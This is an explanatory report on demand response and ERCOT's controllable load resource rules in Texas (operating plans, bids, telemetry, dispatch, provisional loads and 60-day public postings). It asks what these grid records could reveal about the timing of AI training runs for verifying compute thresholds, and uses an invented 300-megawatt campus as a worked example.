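# What demand response and controllable load programs reveal about data-center operations

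## Flexible electricity loads and why the timing of AI training matters

Demand response is a change in a customer's electricity use at the request of a grid operator or utility, or in response to price. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, measures the change against the customer's normal pattern of consumption. In the past, demand response came mostly from many small customers, and grid operators often needed an intermediary to combine them into a dependable resource. Data centers are much larger customers. *Grid Integration of Large Loads* (Matevosyan and Mai, 2026) describes new sites that draw hundreds of megawatts each, often directly from the high-voltage transmission system. ERCOT, which operates the grid and wholesale power market serving most of Texas, estimates that one megawatt covers about 250 residential customers at peak hours (Butler, 2026, *ERCOT Operations*). A single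 data center can therefore affect a whole region's grid by cutting its use for an hour.

Data centers that train AI models may, if they take part in demand response, have to report how much power they use, how much they expect to use, and how they respond to instructions. Grid operators collect this information to keep the power supply reliable, but it may also give outsiders some idea of when a large AI training run starts, pauses or ends.

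### How a grid stays in balance

Power plants have to produce electricity at almost the same moment that customers use it. In each area, an organization called a balancing authority, or grid operator, keeps supply and demand equal. The U.S. Department of Energy's *How it Works*, an explainer for state and local officials, counts more than 60 in the United States. Some are utilities, while others are independent bodies that also run electricity markets. ERCOT is unusual because, as the EIA (the U.S. government's energy statistics agency) points out, the balancing authority, the regional market organization and the physical grid are all one system.

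When electricity supply falls short of demand, the frequency of the alternating current drops. If it drops far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which reduces supply and lowers the frequency further. This cycle can black out the whole grid.

Grid operators match electricity supply to demand in two stages. The day before, they forecast demand for each hour and decide which power plants should be running. On the day, they adjust those plants up and down as demand differs from the forecast, with automatic controls making the finest corrections. Operators also hold some capacity in reserve in case a large plant fails.

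Operators have traditionally done nearly all of this adjusting on the supply side, because most customers use as much power as they want. That gets harder when demand grows faster than the equipment to serve it. Matevosyan and Mai write that a large load can come online within two to three years, while new generation can take longer and new transmission lines more than ten years. In *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026), a paper for its board, ERCOT expects demand to outpace new generation. A data center that agrees to use less when power is scarce eases the problem, because nobody has to build new plants and lines just to serve it during those hours.

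Data centers are sometimes paid to reduce their computing, but they usually earn far more by continuing it. A faster connection to the grid is often a stronger incentive. Texas law offers a quicker route to large loads that commit to being flexible, and Google has signed agreements with utilities on similar terms.

Matevosyan and Mai describe flexibility in terms of how much warning the customer needs, how long the reduction lasts, how large it is, and how often the operator can ask for it. A data center can draw less power from the grid by stopping some of its computing, postponing it, or moving it to another region. It can also carry on computing and run on its own batteries or generators. A meter at the grid connection would show a drop in all of these cases, so the drop alone would not show whether the computers had slowed down.

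### Continuous dispatch, curtailment events and emergency orders

Under continuous dispatch, the grid operator schedules a load much as it schedules a power plant. The data center submits bids that state how much power it is willing to buy at each price. The operator's software compares these bids with generators' offers and sends back a consumption level, repeating the calculation every few minutes. A site might bid to use 200 megawatts when power is cheap and only 50 when it is expensive. On most days it would repeatedly receive the same instruction to use 200 megawatts.

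Ela and Garza (2026), in *Electricity Market Design Evolution under Large Loads*, point to ERCOT's controllable load resource as a model that other regions could adopt. This is a registered load that can raise or lower its consumption as ERCOT directs. It must follow strict scheduling rules and supply telemetry, which is automatic readings sent to a control center every few seconds. A company called a scheduling entity sends the load's data and bids to ERCOT and receives ERCOT's instructions for it.

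Curtailment events happen less often. The customer agrees in advance to reduce its electricity use when asked, perhaps by a set amount for a set number of hours. The utility gives notice before each event, and the customer returns to normal use afterward. The reduction is hard to measure because it depends on an estimate of how much the customer would have used otherwise. This estimate, called the baseline, can be wrong. If a training run was about to finish anyway, a baseline drawn from the previous few days would be too high, and the data center would get credit for a reduction it never had to make.

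Grid operators also call such events. ERCOT's Emergency Response Service, for instance, contracts with customers to cut their electricity use within 10 or 30 minutes when reserves run low. Butler notes that these customers do not have to register as load resources, so customers can join some demand response programs without accepting the obligations of continuous dispatch.

Emergency orders to cut power are mandatory. The Department of Energy describes three levels of alert. At the first, the grid operator calls on all available supply. At the second, it typically turns to large customers that have agreed by contract to cut back, and asks the public to save power. At the third, it orders utilities to disconnect customers, often in rotation. That happened in Texas over three days in February 2021, after extreme cold knocked out power plants. Utilities have traditionally carried out these orders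 by disconnecting whole circuits. In June 2026 Butler described a more targeted system under development at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. It would send curtailment instructions to particular categories of large load when ERCOT expects tight conditions.

Some flexible loads fit none of these arrangements and reduce their demand when the market price rises, without a bid or an instruction. Ela and Garza warn that "flexibility without coordination may be worse than no flexibility", since the grid operator may already have scheduled generation for demand that then disappears. Records of these loads are also the least informative to study later, because they contain no instruction that would explain the drop.

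### Readings, schedules and responses

Programs like these can produce three kinds of information, and it is easy to confuse them.

A reading is a measurement of what is happening now, such as "this site is drawing 100 megawatts." Operators rely on constant readings. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, they receive updated supply and demand figures every two seconds, according to TVA's *Keeping the Grid Balanced*.

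A schedule is a load's own statement of what it expects to do, whereas a forecast is the grid operator's estimate. For example, a data center might report that it expects to use 100 megawatts between four and five o'clock. ERCOT's version, the operating plan, gives a resource's expected status and limits for each hour of the next seven days. A schedule can be wrong or deliberately cautious.

A response is what the load does after an instruction, so identifying one requires at least a record of the instruction and a reading of the load. Suppose the operator tells the site to drop from 100 megawatts to 60, and ten minutes later the reading is 62. The site has responded almost fully. If the reading instead falls to 62 with no instruction and nothing in the schedule to explain it, something else has happened. A job may have crashed or finished, or the site may have switched to its own generators.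 The reading is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the other records.

How much a set of meter readings can show also depends on the sampling interval, which is the time between readings, and on averaging. An averaged reading is the mean power over a period, called the averaging window, instead of the power at one instant.

A computing cluster might draw 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds, then 70 megawatts for 0.3 seconds, and repeat this cycle every second. A meter that averages over exactly one second would report 91 megawatts every time, and no later analysis could recover the swing from those readings.

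Slow sampling can also make a meter show a pattern that does not exist, because following a repeating pattern takes more than two readings per repetition. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the example of a cycle that repeats nine times in ten seconds. Sampled once a second, it looks like a single swing lasting the full ten seconds.

Longer events are much easier to detect in averaged power data. If the same cluster pauses for an hour, even five-minute averages will show it clearly. But if its power falls from 100 megawatts to 25 for twenty seconds, a five-minute average drops by only 5 megawatts, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

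### What a training run does to power

To train an AI model, large numbers of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), work through a dataset and gradually adjust the model's internal values, or parameters, so that it makes better predictions. A training run can last from days to months. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting load as fairly steady from hour to hour but highly variable from second to second.

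When a training run starts, many chips go from idle to heavy use at about the same time. Grid operators find this difficult to anticipate. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) warns that training sites can start and stop "at a moment's notice."

Once the run is under way, the chips repeat a cycle in which they make predictions on a batch of data, measure the errors, calculate how each parameter contributed to them, and adjust the parameters. In a large run, each chip handles a share of the batch, and then all of them exchange results before moving on. Calculating takes much more power than exchanging results. Because the chips work in lockstep, their power use rises and falls together, which produces large swings in the total. Kimpson and colleagues put the cycle at about once a second, while *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing out these swings, puts it at every few seconds.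 The pace depends on the model and the hardware, and it drifts during a run because every step has to wait for the slowest chip.

A training run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model in its current state. If something breaks, training can resume from that copy, although the chips must repeat any work done since it was saved (*Checkmate*, 2025). Saving a full copy can take seconds to minutes and leave chips idle, according to *GoCkpt* (2025). *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the effect as a short, deep drop in power followed by a steep recovery. These power dips may fade if training runs adopt methods like the one in *GoCkpt*, which saves the model while training continues.

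Failures cause less orderly drops in power. One broken machine can halt an entire run, which then has to reconfigure and restart. Meier and colleagues say this can happen tens of times a day. When the run finally ends, power falls toward idle and stays there until the operator gives the chips new work. If several data centers were sharing the run, their power may drop at the same time.

Demand for inference, the use of a finished model to answer users' requests, follows people's habits, so it rises and falls over the day and the week. Requests arrive at irregular times and take varying amounts of work, and the software keeps changing which ones it processes together. Kimpson and colleagues therefore expect inference to lack the steady rhythm of training, even though its power use can swing just as much. Fine-tuning, where a developer adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose, falls between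 the two and tends to come in bursts.

Inference is harder to postpone than training because somebody is waiting for the answer. Training happens before a model has any users, and checkpoints let it stop and resume without losing much. Training is therefore better suited to demand response, but a data center's owner cannot always offer it. When the owner rents space to several companies, the tenants decide what to run, so the owner may deal with the utility but have little say over the computing.

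### Why outsiders want to know when training happens

Some AI rules and proposals apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act contains such a threshold, as did a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. Computation is an imperfect stand-in for risk, but it is easier to measure than what a model might do.

A threshold is useful only if someone can check compliance with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check that a rival's data centers were not carrying out a prohibited training run. The approach is to locate the AI chips, set aside sites that can't support a large run, and then verify what the remaining sites are doing.

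The total computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips times the operations each completes per second times the length of the run in seconds. A site's power use roughly indicates how many chips are busy. If an overseer also knew when training started and stopped, it could estimate whether the total might have crossed the threshold. Without those dates, it could only assume that the chips were training the whole time.

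Kimpson and colleagues argue that relying on chip activity logs or staff interviews requires an overseer to trust hardware or people under the data center operator's control. The overseer can avoid this by using its own tamper-evident power meter. Demand response data provide less independence from the operator, since they come from a system built for other purposes and may reach the grid operator through a company acting for the electricity customer.

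It is far from settled whether power data could reveal what work a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably be difficult if a well-resourced government were trying to disguise the work. Kimpson and colleagues are more optimistic, but their approach assumes a meter fast enough to follow the training cycle, and they tested it on simulated data. Companies may also be cautious about sharing the data, since Matevosyan and Mai report that developers often treat their sites' demand profiles as proprietary.

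Two questions remain. The first is which quantities a data center reports to the grid operator, how often it reports them, and who else can access them. The second is what anyone could infer about training from that information, since a pause requested by the grid operator, a crashed job and a finished run can all begin with the same fall in power.

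## What a controllable load must report to the Texas grid operator

A data center that registers in Texas as a controllable load resource sends ERCOT information at every stage, from a schedule for connecting the site to readings every few seconds once it is running. The standard fields cover how much power the site uses, how much it could use and how quickly it can change its use. None of these fields identifies the workload, so ERCOT does not learn from them whether a site is training a model or answering users' requests.

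Suppose a company owns a 300-megawatt campus that uses 200 megawatts for training, 60 for inference and 40 for cooling and other overhead. The company is willing to pause training, but not inference, when power is expensive. For simplicity, assume that paused chips draw no power and that overhead stays at 40 megawatts. The campus can then run at any level between 100 and 300 megawatts.

### Registration and the commissioning plan

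The developer of a large site prepares a load commissioning plan before the site connects to the grid. ERCOT's *Related to PGRR145, Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026), a set of rule changes the Texas utility commission approved on June 18, 2026, defines the plan as a schedule of dates and cumulative peak demand. The schedule runs from the day the site first receives power to the day it reaches full size. The invented campus might list 100 megawatts in March 2028, 200 megawatts that September and 300 megawatts the following March.

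This gives ERCOT an early idea of how large a training run the site could support. Unless the campus has its own generators, it can't start a 200-megawatt run while its grid connection supplies only 100. But the plan does not cover which chips the company will install or what it will use them for, so a site built only for inference could file the same schedule.

Registration adds mostly administrative details. The owner registers itself and the load with ERCOT and appoints a scheduling entity to handle the data from then on. ERCOT accepts operating plans only from scheduling entities, so the figures may come from a company that does not run the computers and may not know what work they are doing.

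### The operating plan

For each hour of the seven-day operating plan, the scheduling entity gives ERCOT the load's expected status, its normal high and low limits, a pair of emergency limits, and the amount of each reserve service it could provide. Reserve services are capacity that ERCOT buys so it can call on extra generation or reduced demand at short notice.

When the load's availability changes, the scheduling entity must update the plan as soon as it reasonably can, and within 60 minutes. The only exceptions are when updating it would endanger people or equipment. If a cooling failure at 9:10 shut down 50 megawatts of computing at the invented campus, ERCOT should have a corrected plan by 10:10. ERCOT would already know about the drop from telemetry. The five-minute dispatch, the calculation that sets each resource's level, also takes a load's status from telemetry instead of the plan.

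The meaning of the high limit depends on the type of load. Non-controllable load resources do not follow the five-minute dispatch. They provide reserves by switching off when ERCOT orders it or when the grid's frequency drops too far. Under the rules, the high limit for these loads should equal their expected power use, which makes the plan a forecast. The rules contain no such instruction for controllable loads. A controllable load's high and low limits mark the range within which ERCOT can adjust its power use, which could end up anywhere in that range.

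Suppose the invented campus expects its training run to finish at 2 p.m. on Wednesday. It has no other job ready, but it keeps the chips available in case one arrives. The table shows part of its operating plan, next to the plan it might submit if it had registered as a non-controllable load.

| Hour on Wednesday (invented) | Status | Controllable: high limit | Controllable: low limit | Non-controllable: expected use |
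|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–1 p.m. | Available | 300 MW | 100 MW | 300 MW |
| 1–2 p.m. | Available | 300 MW | 100 MW | 300 MW |
| 2–3 p.m. | Available | 300 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 3–4 p.m. | Available | 300 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |

As a non-controllable load, the campus would give ERCOT up to a week's notice of a 200-megawatt drop. If it were a controllable load instead, it could submit the same limits for every hour, although its scheduling entity would strongly hint at the drop by cutting the high limit to 100 megawatts at 2 p.m. A data center under the stricter obligations of continuous dispatch may therefore reveal less about its future consumption than one that only provides emergency reserves.

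ERCOT asks a controllable load for its limits because it sets the load's level itself and needs to know how far up or down the load can go. A forecast would be out of date as soon as the price changed.

### Bids

ERCOT requires the price in a load's bid to stay level or fall as the quantity rises. The first megawatts go to the work the company values most, and the last go to the work it would give up first.

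The invented campus does not bid for its first 100 megawatts, because it has told ERCOT that it cannot run below that level. It bids $400 per megawatt-hour for the next 140 megawatts, which it uses to train its main model, and $90 for the remaining 60, which it uses for less urgent training experiments. It will run at 300 megawatts if the price is $50, at 240 if the price is $120, and at 100 if the price is $500.

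If a bid covers only part of the range between the limits, ERCOT extends the bid's highest price down to the low limit to cover the rest, so the company has a reason to bid for the full range. If the campus had submitted only its $90 bid for the last 60 megawatts, ERCOT would have applied $90 to the main training run too.

These prices give some idea of how much the company values its computing at a particular time, but they are a poor guide to what it is computing. An urgent training run and a large inference contract might justify the same bid, and the bid also depends on the company's electricity contract and the cost of stopping and restarting a job.

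### Telemetry

Section 6.5.5.2 of ERCOT's market rules lists the readings a load resource must send while it operates. The text below follows ERCOT's *Creation of Non-Settled Generator (NSG)* (2026), a proposed amendment that reproduces the section as it stood in August 2026 and leaves the requirements for loads unchanged. The table shows what the invented campus might send shortly before its training run ends. The campus provides no reserve services, so it does not need the fields for them.

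| Field | Meaning | Invented record, Wednesday 1:34:00 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Net real power consumption | What the load is drawing now | 298 MW |
| Maximum power consumption | Upper limit for dispatch | 300 MW |
| Low power consumption | Lower limit for dispatch | 100 MW |
| Resource status | Whether ERCOT can dispatch the load | Available |
| Breaker status | Whether the load's switch is open or closed, where this applies | Closed |
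| Net reactive power | Power that flows back and forth and affects voltage, without doing useful work | 40 MVAr |
| Normal ramp rates | How fast the load can rise or fall, averaged over five minutes | 30 MW per minute each way |

A controllable load at a single site must report reactive power if it can vary its demand by 10 megawatts or more, which almost any large training campus could do. The rules also allow ERCOT and a scheduling entity to agree on extra data for managing reliability. In principle, they could agree on a signal that a large training job was about to start, but that would be a private arrangement with a particular site rather than a standard field.

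Loads send these readings every two seconds, according to the communications handbook that ERCOT (2025) issued in April. That edition predates ERCOT's latest market redesign, so a later one could have changed the rate. ERCOT sends back a new set point, the exact level it wants at that moment, every four seconds. It normally recalculates the underlying dispatch instruction about every five minutes.

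The market rules allow an error of up to three percent in real-time data used for reliability. For the invented campus at full power, that is about 9 megawatts either way. A steady error could make an outsider's estimate of the number of busy chips too high or too low, but it would not hide a change in consumption, since it would affect the readings before and after by about the same proportion.

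Each reading has a name that identifies the company, the type of equipment, the station, the quantity, the particular piece of equipment and the unit. ERCOT's system also records whether the value was measured, calculated, estimated or entered by hand, which helps ERCOT judge how far to trust it. The campus sends one total for all its computers, so this information doesn't help anyone separate training from inference.

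#### What changed in the market redesign

Under its redesign, known as real-time co-optimization, ERCOT buys energy and reserves in the same five-minute calculation. Before the redesign, loads reported which reserve services they were responsible for providing. They now report how much of each service they can provide, and ERCOT decides what to buy (Pataray, 2025, *Load Resource Overview and Changes Introduced With the Real-Time Co-Optimization*).

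The format depends on the service. For responsive reserve, which acts quickly when the frequency drops, the load reports a capability in megawatts. For slower services, it reports a rate. For example, ERCOT's *RTC+B Telemetry Changes* (2024) defines the rate for non-spinning reserve as the change a resource can make in 30 minutes divided by 30. If the invented campus could shed 60 megawatts in 30 minutes, it would report 2 megawatts per minute. For contingency reserve, the rate is the change possible in 10 minutes divided by 10.

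A reserve figure might fall because a training run had reached a point where stopping would be costly or because a cooling pump had broken, and ERCOT would receive the same number in either case.

The redesign also removed detail from the status field. Pataray lists seven discontinued codes, and only two remain: ONL, for a load that is online and available, and OUTL, for one that is not.

A controllable load that provides non-spinning reserve must still send one forward-looking field, its "scheduled power consumption", which is the level it would run at if ERCOT did not call on that reserve. ERCOT can measure the reduction against this level, much like a baseline. ERCOT also requires a forecast of consumption two hours ahead, but only from groups of smaller sites that provide non-spinning reserve together. A large data center registered on its own does not send that forecast, and if it provides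 no non-spinning reserve, it does not send scheduled power consumption either.

For most large controllable loads, ERCOT receives an excellent record of current consumption and a range of possible future consumption, but not the site's own forecast of how much it will use two hours later.

Organizations other than ERCOT can also see a load's telemetry. The scheduling entity already has the data, and ERCOT must provide it to the connecting utility if the utility pays the cost. ERCOT also publishes some of the data for each named load after 60 days.

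### Dispatch instructions and the performance check

The five-minute dispatch takes account of bids, offers, telemetry and the limits of the transmission network. Its main output for a controllable load is the dispatch instruction, a consumption level in megawatts. ERCOT also makes available to the scheduling entity a non-binding projection of instructions for at least the next 15 minutes. A data center can use it to anticipate when it may have to reduce its consumption.

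At 1:35 p.m. on Wednesday, the price that applies to the invented campus rises from $50 to $120 per megawatt-hour. This is above the $90 the company bid for its less urgent experiments, so ERCOT sends a dispatch instruction of 240 megawatts.

ERCOT describes a set point that moves from the old instruction to the new one over four minutes, plus any adjustment for regulation, the reserve service that corrects small imbalances from moment to moment. The campus does not provide regulation, so for a 60-megawatt reduction its set point falls by 15 megawatts a minute, or 1 megawatt every four seconds.

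| Time (invented) | Dispatch instruction | Set point | Power consumption reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:34 p.m. | 300 MW | 300 MW | 298 MW |
| 1:35 p.m. | 240 MW | 300 MW | 298 MW |
| 1:37 p.m. | 240 MW | 270 MW | 272 MW |
| 1:39 p.m. | 240 MW | 240 MW | 241 MW |

ERCOT can tell from these records that the campus followed an instruction, but not whether the company paused any experiments or which ones.

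ERCOT then checks how closely the load followed its instructions. According to Pataray, ERCOT has evaluated controllable loads against the four-second set point since the redesign and reports on their performance each month. A load that provides certain fast reserves must also show that it responded when the grid's frequency was disturbed.

Non-controllable loads face a different test because they have no continuous set point to follow. ERCOT averages a load's consumption over the five minutes before a deployment order and measures the reduction from that average. The load must deliver more than 95 percent but less than 150 percent of the reduction ERCOT asked for. If it fails twice within 365 days, ERCOT may suspend it from providing the service.

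Both checks measure only megawatts. A company could pass them every month without telling ERCOT anything about how it reduces its load, and ERCOT has no operational need to ask as long as the power changes when it should.

### Dispatch and pricing by location

A pending rule change, NPRR1188, will alter how ERCOT dispatches large controllable loads. (An NPRR, or Nodal Protocol Revision Request, is a proposed change to ERCOT's market rules.) The new wording is already in the rules, but it takes effect only when ERCOT's systems are ready, and the rules give no date for that.

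The five-minute dispatch currently treats a controllable load's bid as if its consumption were spread across every connection point in a large area called a load zone. This makes the load less useful for relieving congestion. If the power line that feeds the hypothetical campus were overloaded, cutting the campus's consumption by 100 megawatts would take a lot of current off that line. But the software models most of the reduction as happening elsewhere in the zone, so it calculates little benefit.

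Under NPRR1188, the bid will apply at the load's own location, known as a resource node. The campus's instructions will reflect conditions on nearby lines, and it may have to reduce its power use even when prices in the rest of the zone are low. Groups of small sites will keep bidding across their zone. Large controllable loads will also be able to submit the same kind of bid curve in the day-ahead market.

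Anyone interpreting the records will need the local price, because a reduction that makes no sense at the zone's average price might be a normal response to congestion. An analyst who saw only the average could mistake the reduction for a training run that the company had stopped for its own reasons.

#### Separate meters

NPRR1188 also requires a controllable load to be metered separately from all other loads and generation, so what the readings show will depend heavily on what the company registers. If the invented campus registers everything behind one meter, the readings will combine training, inference and cooling. If it puts its training halls on their own meter and registers only those, ERCOT will receive a record that follows training much more closely. No ERCOT field will identify the load as training, but anyone who knows what each building is used for could work it out.

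Separate metering also makes it harder to confuse a drop in computing with a switch to on-site generators, since generators will no longer sit behind the controllable load's meter. Switching to batteries inside the computing equipment could still look like a drop in computing.

ERCOT's August 2026 draft would also require owners of generators above 10 megawatts to send telemetry on their output if the generators can run in parallel with the grid and ERCOT does not pay for their exports. ERCOT could then see whether a site had started its own generators when its grid consumption fell. ERCOT's rule-revision committee recommended approval on August 12, though the proposal still had further steps to go through.

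#### New status codes

Under the current rules, a controllable load that cannot follow dispatch instructions can report itself as unavailable while still using power. NPRR1188 will end this for large individual loads, which will be able to report the code OUTL only when they are offline and using no power. A load that is still using power but cannot follow dispatch instructions will have to report ONHOLD and have "a valid and verifiable operational reason" for doing so. Another code, ONTEST, will cover operational testing.

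While a load is on hold, its dispatch instruction will copy its latest power reading. Suppose the invented campus has a network fault, and its power swings between 150 and 250 megawatts for 20 minutes while engineers restart the training run. If ERCOT accepts this as a valid reason for the hold, the records will contain the status code ONHOLD and instructions that follow the swings. Someone who ignored the status code might conclude that ERCOT had asked for the swings.

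The ONHOLD code will mark periods when something unusual was happening, but it will not show whether the cause was a crashed training run or an electrical fault, because the telemetry does not include the reason for the hold.

Two further changes tighten ERCOT's control. A controllable load may use power only when ERCOT dispatches it. If no bid is submitted for the load, ERCOT will set its bid at the value of lost load, an administrative estimate of what a power cut costs customers. A load without a submitted bid will therefore keep running in all but the most extreme conditions.

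### Provisional controllable load resources

The NPRR1325 changes, which Texas approved in June 2026, create a new category of controllable load for large sites that want to connect before the grid can reliably serve all of their demand.

ERCOT will study many connection requests together in a one-time study called Batch Zero to determine how much power it can promise each site in each year. A site that wants more can agree to become a provisional controllable load resource. It can then draw additional power whenever the grid has spare capacity, as long as it follows ERCOT's instructions and stays registered.

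Joining is voluntary. A developer that wanted ERCOT to study its site on these terms had to send a notarized declaration to its utility by July 10, 2026. The developer makes a binding commitment only after seeing the study's results, and at that stage it can still withdraw and accept the smaller amount of guaranteed power. The declaration must include the names of the company and the facility, the address and an ERCOT reference number, but no information about computing is required.

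Suppose ERCOT finds that it can promise the hypothetical campus 100 megawatts until 2031. If the company declines to join the program, it has enough power for inference and cooling but none for training. If it joins, it can use up to 300 megawatts when conditions allow, but its whole training operation depends on instructions from ERCOT. The company must also acknowledge that ERCOT does not guarantee it can ever serve the full 300.

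The 100-megawatt figure becomes the most the company can report as the campus's low power consumption, even to protect a training run that is close to finishing. The company can report a lower figure if it is able to cut further.

Provisional loads cannot provide reserve services, so they will not report reserve capabilities or scheduled power consumption to ERCOT. In that respect, ERCOT will know less about a provisional load than about an ordinary controllable load that sells non-spinning reserve.

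#### Ramp limits

ERCOT limits how quickly a provisional load can change its consumption. Each minute, the load must be able to reduce its power by 10 to 20 percent of the difference between its maximum and low power consumption, and it can increase its power by no more than 20 percent of that difference.

For the invented campus, the difference is 200 megawatts, so it must be able to reduce its load by 20 to 40 megawatts a minute and can increase it by no more than 40 a minute. Shutting down all of its training would take five to ten minutes. Starting a 200-megawatt training run would take at least five minutes, even if the chips could reach full power in seconds.

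These limits make deliberate starts and stops more gradual, so sudden drops stand out more. If the campus's load drops by 200 megawatts in one second, the campus has either had a fault or broken the rules, unless ERCOT told it to change its load faster to protect the grid.

ERCOT checks compliance minute by minute and expects a load to meet the limits in at least 90 percent of the minutes that count each month. In a 30-day month in which every minute counted, a load could miss the limits for a total of 72 hours and still pass. A training run that crashes a few times a day should not put the site's status at risk, as long as each crash affects only a few minutes. ERCOT may revoke the qualification of a load that repeatedly falls short.

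#### Bid caps

ERCOT will sometimes limit the bids of provisional loads, because a company with a valuable training run might otherwise bid high enough to override the software's safeguards. It does not limit the bids of ordinary controllable loads.

The five-minute dispatch caps the cost of keeping each part of the network within its limits. If relieving an overloaded line would cost more than the cap, the software leaves the line overloaded. A provisional load with a very high bid could therefore keep running at full power while the line serving it stayed overloaded.

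To prevent this, ERCOT first lists the network limits whose cost has reached at least 90 percent of the maximum. If one of them is still a problem in the next dispatch, ERCOT looks for provisional loads that could help. A load qualifies if each megawatt it gives up would take at least 0.02 megawatts off the affected equipment. ERCOT then calculates the cap as follows:

*Bid cap = system energy price + (maximum price for the network limit × the load's effect on it) − $0.01*

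If several network limits are under strain, ERCOT uses the one that gives the lowest cap.

Suppose the maximum price for relieving a line is $5,000, the system energy price is $40, and each megawatt the hypothetical campus gives up would take 0.1 megawatts off the line. The campus's bid is then capped at $40 plus $500 minus one cent, or $539.99 per megawatt-hour. If the price for relieving the line reached its maximum, power at the campus would cost $540. Even a bid at the cap would be one cent too low, so ERCOT would reduce the campus's load before it accepted an overload.

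The earlier $400 bid is below this cap, so it would not change. If the company were days from finishing an important model and raised its bid to $2,000, ERCOT would still treat the bid as $539.99. Parts of the cap's rules take effect only with NPRR1188, because the calculation depends on the load's exact location.

The cap also affects how much can be inferred about the company's intentions from a power record. A cut by an ordinary controllable load suggests that the price of power rose above what the computing was worth to the company, but a provisional load may have to cut its power even though the company would have paid more to continue.

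#### Leaving the category

A provisional load stays in the category until an end date that ERCOT sets in the Batch Zero study, unless ERCOT approves a change of registration sooner. After that date, the load keeps its registration until its owner chooses to change it, either to another type of load resource or to ordinary firm demand, which ERCOT does not dispatch.

An owner who wants to leave early must give at least 120 days' notice. The site then drops back to the amount of power ERCOT originally promised it, and stays there until new studies show that the grid can serve more. The same happens if ERCOT revokes the site's status for breaking the rules. Either would cut the invented campus from 300 megawatts to 100 and end all training on grid power. If the site is sold, the new owner inherits every obligation and has ten days to file an updated declaration.

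The June rules also offer an alternative to companies that bring their own power plant. A large load and a generator can share a grid connection and agree to limit their combined draw from the grid. If they exceed the limit, they have one minute to get back below it. ERCOT generally does not meter the load in such a network directly, because the site's own generation offsets some of its consumption. A pause in training might then show up as less power from the grid, or as less output from the generator with no change at the grid connection.

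#### When the provisional category begins

NPRR1325 takes effect together with PGRR145, the change to ERCOT's planning guide that sets up the Batch Zero process. Even after the approval in June 2026, there can be no provisional loads until ERCOT completes the study and developers then sign interconnection agreements and register their sites.

A state audit of data centers may delay the first bids, telemetry and dispatch records from provisional loads. In August 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reported that a pause on new data-center interconnections was in place. Officials said the pause could affect ERCOT's upcoming long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment. It is unclear how far the pause applies to projects already in Batch Zero, but if it delays their interconnection agreements, it will also delay these records.

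## What Texas publishes about individual controllable loads

ERCOT publishes part of what controllable loads report to it. A Texas rule, which Justia reproduces, requires ERCOT to post totals on its public website after two days and figures for named resources after 60 days. Section 3.2.5 of ERCOT's market rules sets out what each posting contains.

An outsider can use the 60-day records to follow one site's power use through the day, the instructions it received and the prices it was willing to pay. However, no AI data center has been identified among ERCOT's controllable loads, and most large loads of any kind do not take part in the five-minute dispatch. The records would be a good source on AI training if AI data centers appeared in them.

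### Totals after two days

Two days after each operating day, ERCOT posts information from every run of the five-minute dispatch. The information covers the whole system and, where applicable, smaller areas based on a 2003 map of the grid. The most relevant item is a demand curve that combines the bids of all controllable loads. The curve runs from the sum of their low power consumption to the sum of their maximum power consumption.

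Suppose there were only three controllable loads: the invented campus, which can run between 100 and 300 megawatts, and two others with ranges of 0 to 50 and 20 to 150 megawatts. The curve would run from 120 to 500 megawatts and show how much power the three would buy together at each price. Nobody could tell from the curve alone which load placed which bid or how much each one used.

ERCOT withholds these totals if they would reveal a company's protected information. For example, if the campus were the only controllable load in its area, the area's demand curve would be the campus's bid.

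Only three days after the operating day, ERCOT posts the highest-priced bid that the dispatch accepted and the name of whoever submitted it. A company protecting an urgent training run might bid high enough for its bid to be the one posted. But scheduling entities submit the bids, so the name might be the scheduling entity's rather than the company's, and the posting would not include the site's power use.

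### Individual loads after 60 days

After 60 days, ERCOT posts a snapshot of every load resource for each run of the five-minute dispatch, or about 288 a day. Each snapshot lists the resource's name, status, maximum and low power consumption, measured consumption and ramp rates, along with the reserve services the load was able to provide and those ERCOT bought from it. For controllable loads that are online and available, ERCOT adds the dispatch instruction and a second pair of limits, which account for how much the load's consumption can change before the next run. Non-controllable load resources are in the same records, but without the dispatch instruction or second pair of limits.

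ERCOT also posts each load's bid. The state rule forbids ERCOT from disclosing "competitively sensitive consumption data", but the market rules require it to post the measured consumption of named load resources. In practice, the ban does not seem to protect a registered load's readings after 60 days.

For the Wednesday when the price at the invented campus rose to $120, the records might include these rows:

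| Dispatch run (invented) | Status | Low and maximum consumption | Dispatch instruction | Measured consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:30 p.m. | ONL | 100 MW, 300 MW | 300 MW | 298 MW |
| 1:35 p.m. | ONL | 100 MW, 300 MW | 240 MW | 298 MW |
| 1:40 p.m. | ONL | 100 MW, 300 MW | 240 MW | 241 MW |

Each snapshot pairs a new instruction with the power the load was using when ERCOT calculated that instruction, so the response appears in the next row. This is why the campus seems to have ignored its instruction at 1:35.

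The campus's bid shows that the company would give up its last 60 megawatts once the price passed $90. From the bid, the rows above and the price of power, an outsider could work out that the campus cut its consumption because ERCOT told it to, on terms the company had chosen in advance. The outsider could also add up the snapshots to estimate the campus's energy use over a day or a month.

The delay prevents real-time monitoring of a site, but a long training run could still be under way when the first records from it appear. For a 90-day run starting on January 1, ERCOT would post the first day's records on about March 2, with a month of training left.

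NPRR1188, the pending change to how ERCOT dispatches large controllable loads, will require ERCOT to post each bid both as the company submitted it and as ERCOT extended or trimmed it to fit the load's limits. For provisional controllable loads, ERCOT will also post the bid after any cap. In the earlier example, the public would eventually see both the company's $2,000 bid and the $539.99 cap, so the cap would not hide how strongly the company wanted to keep running.

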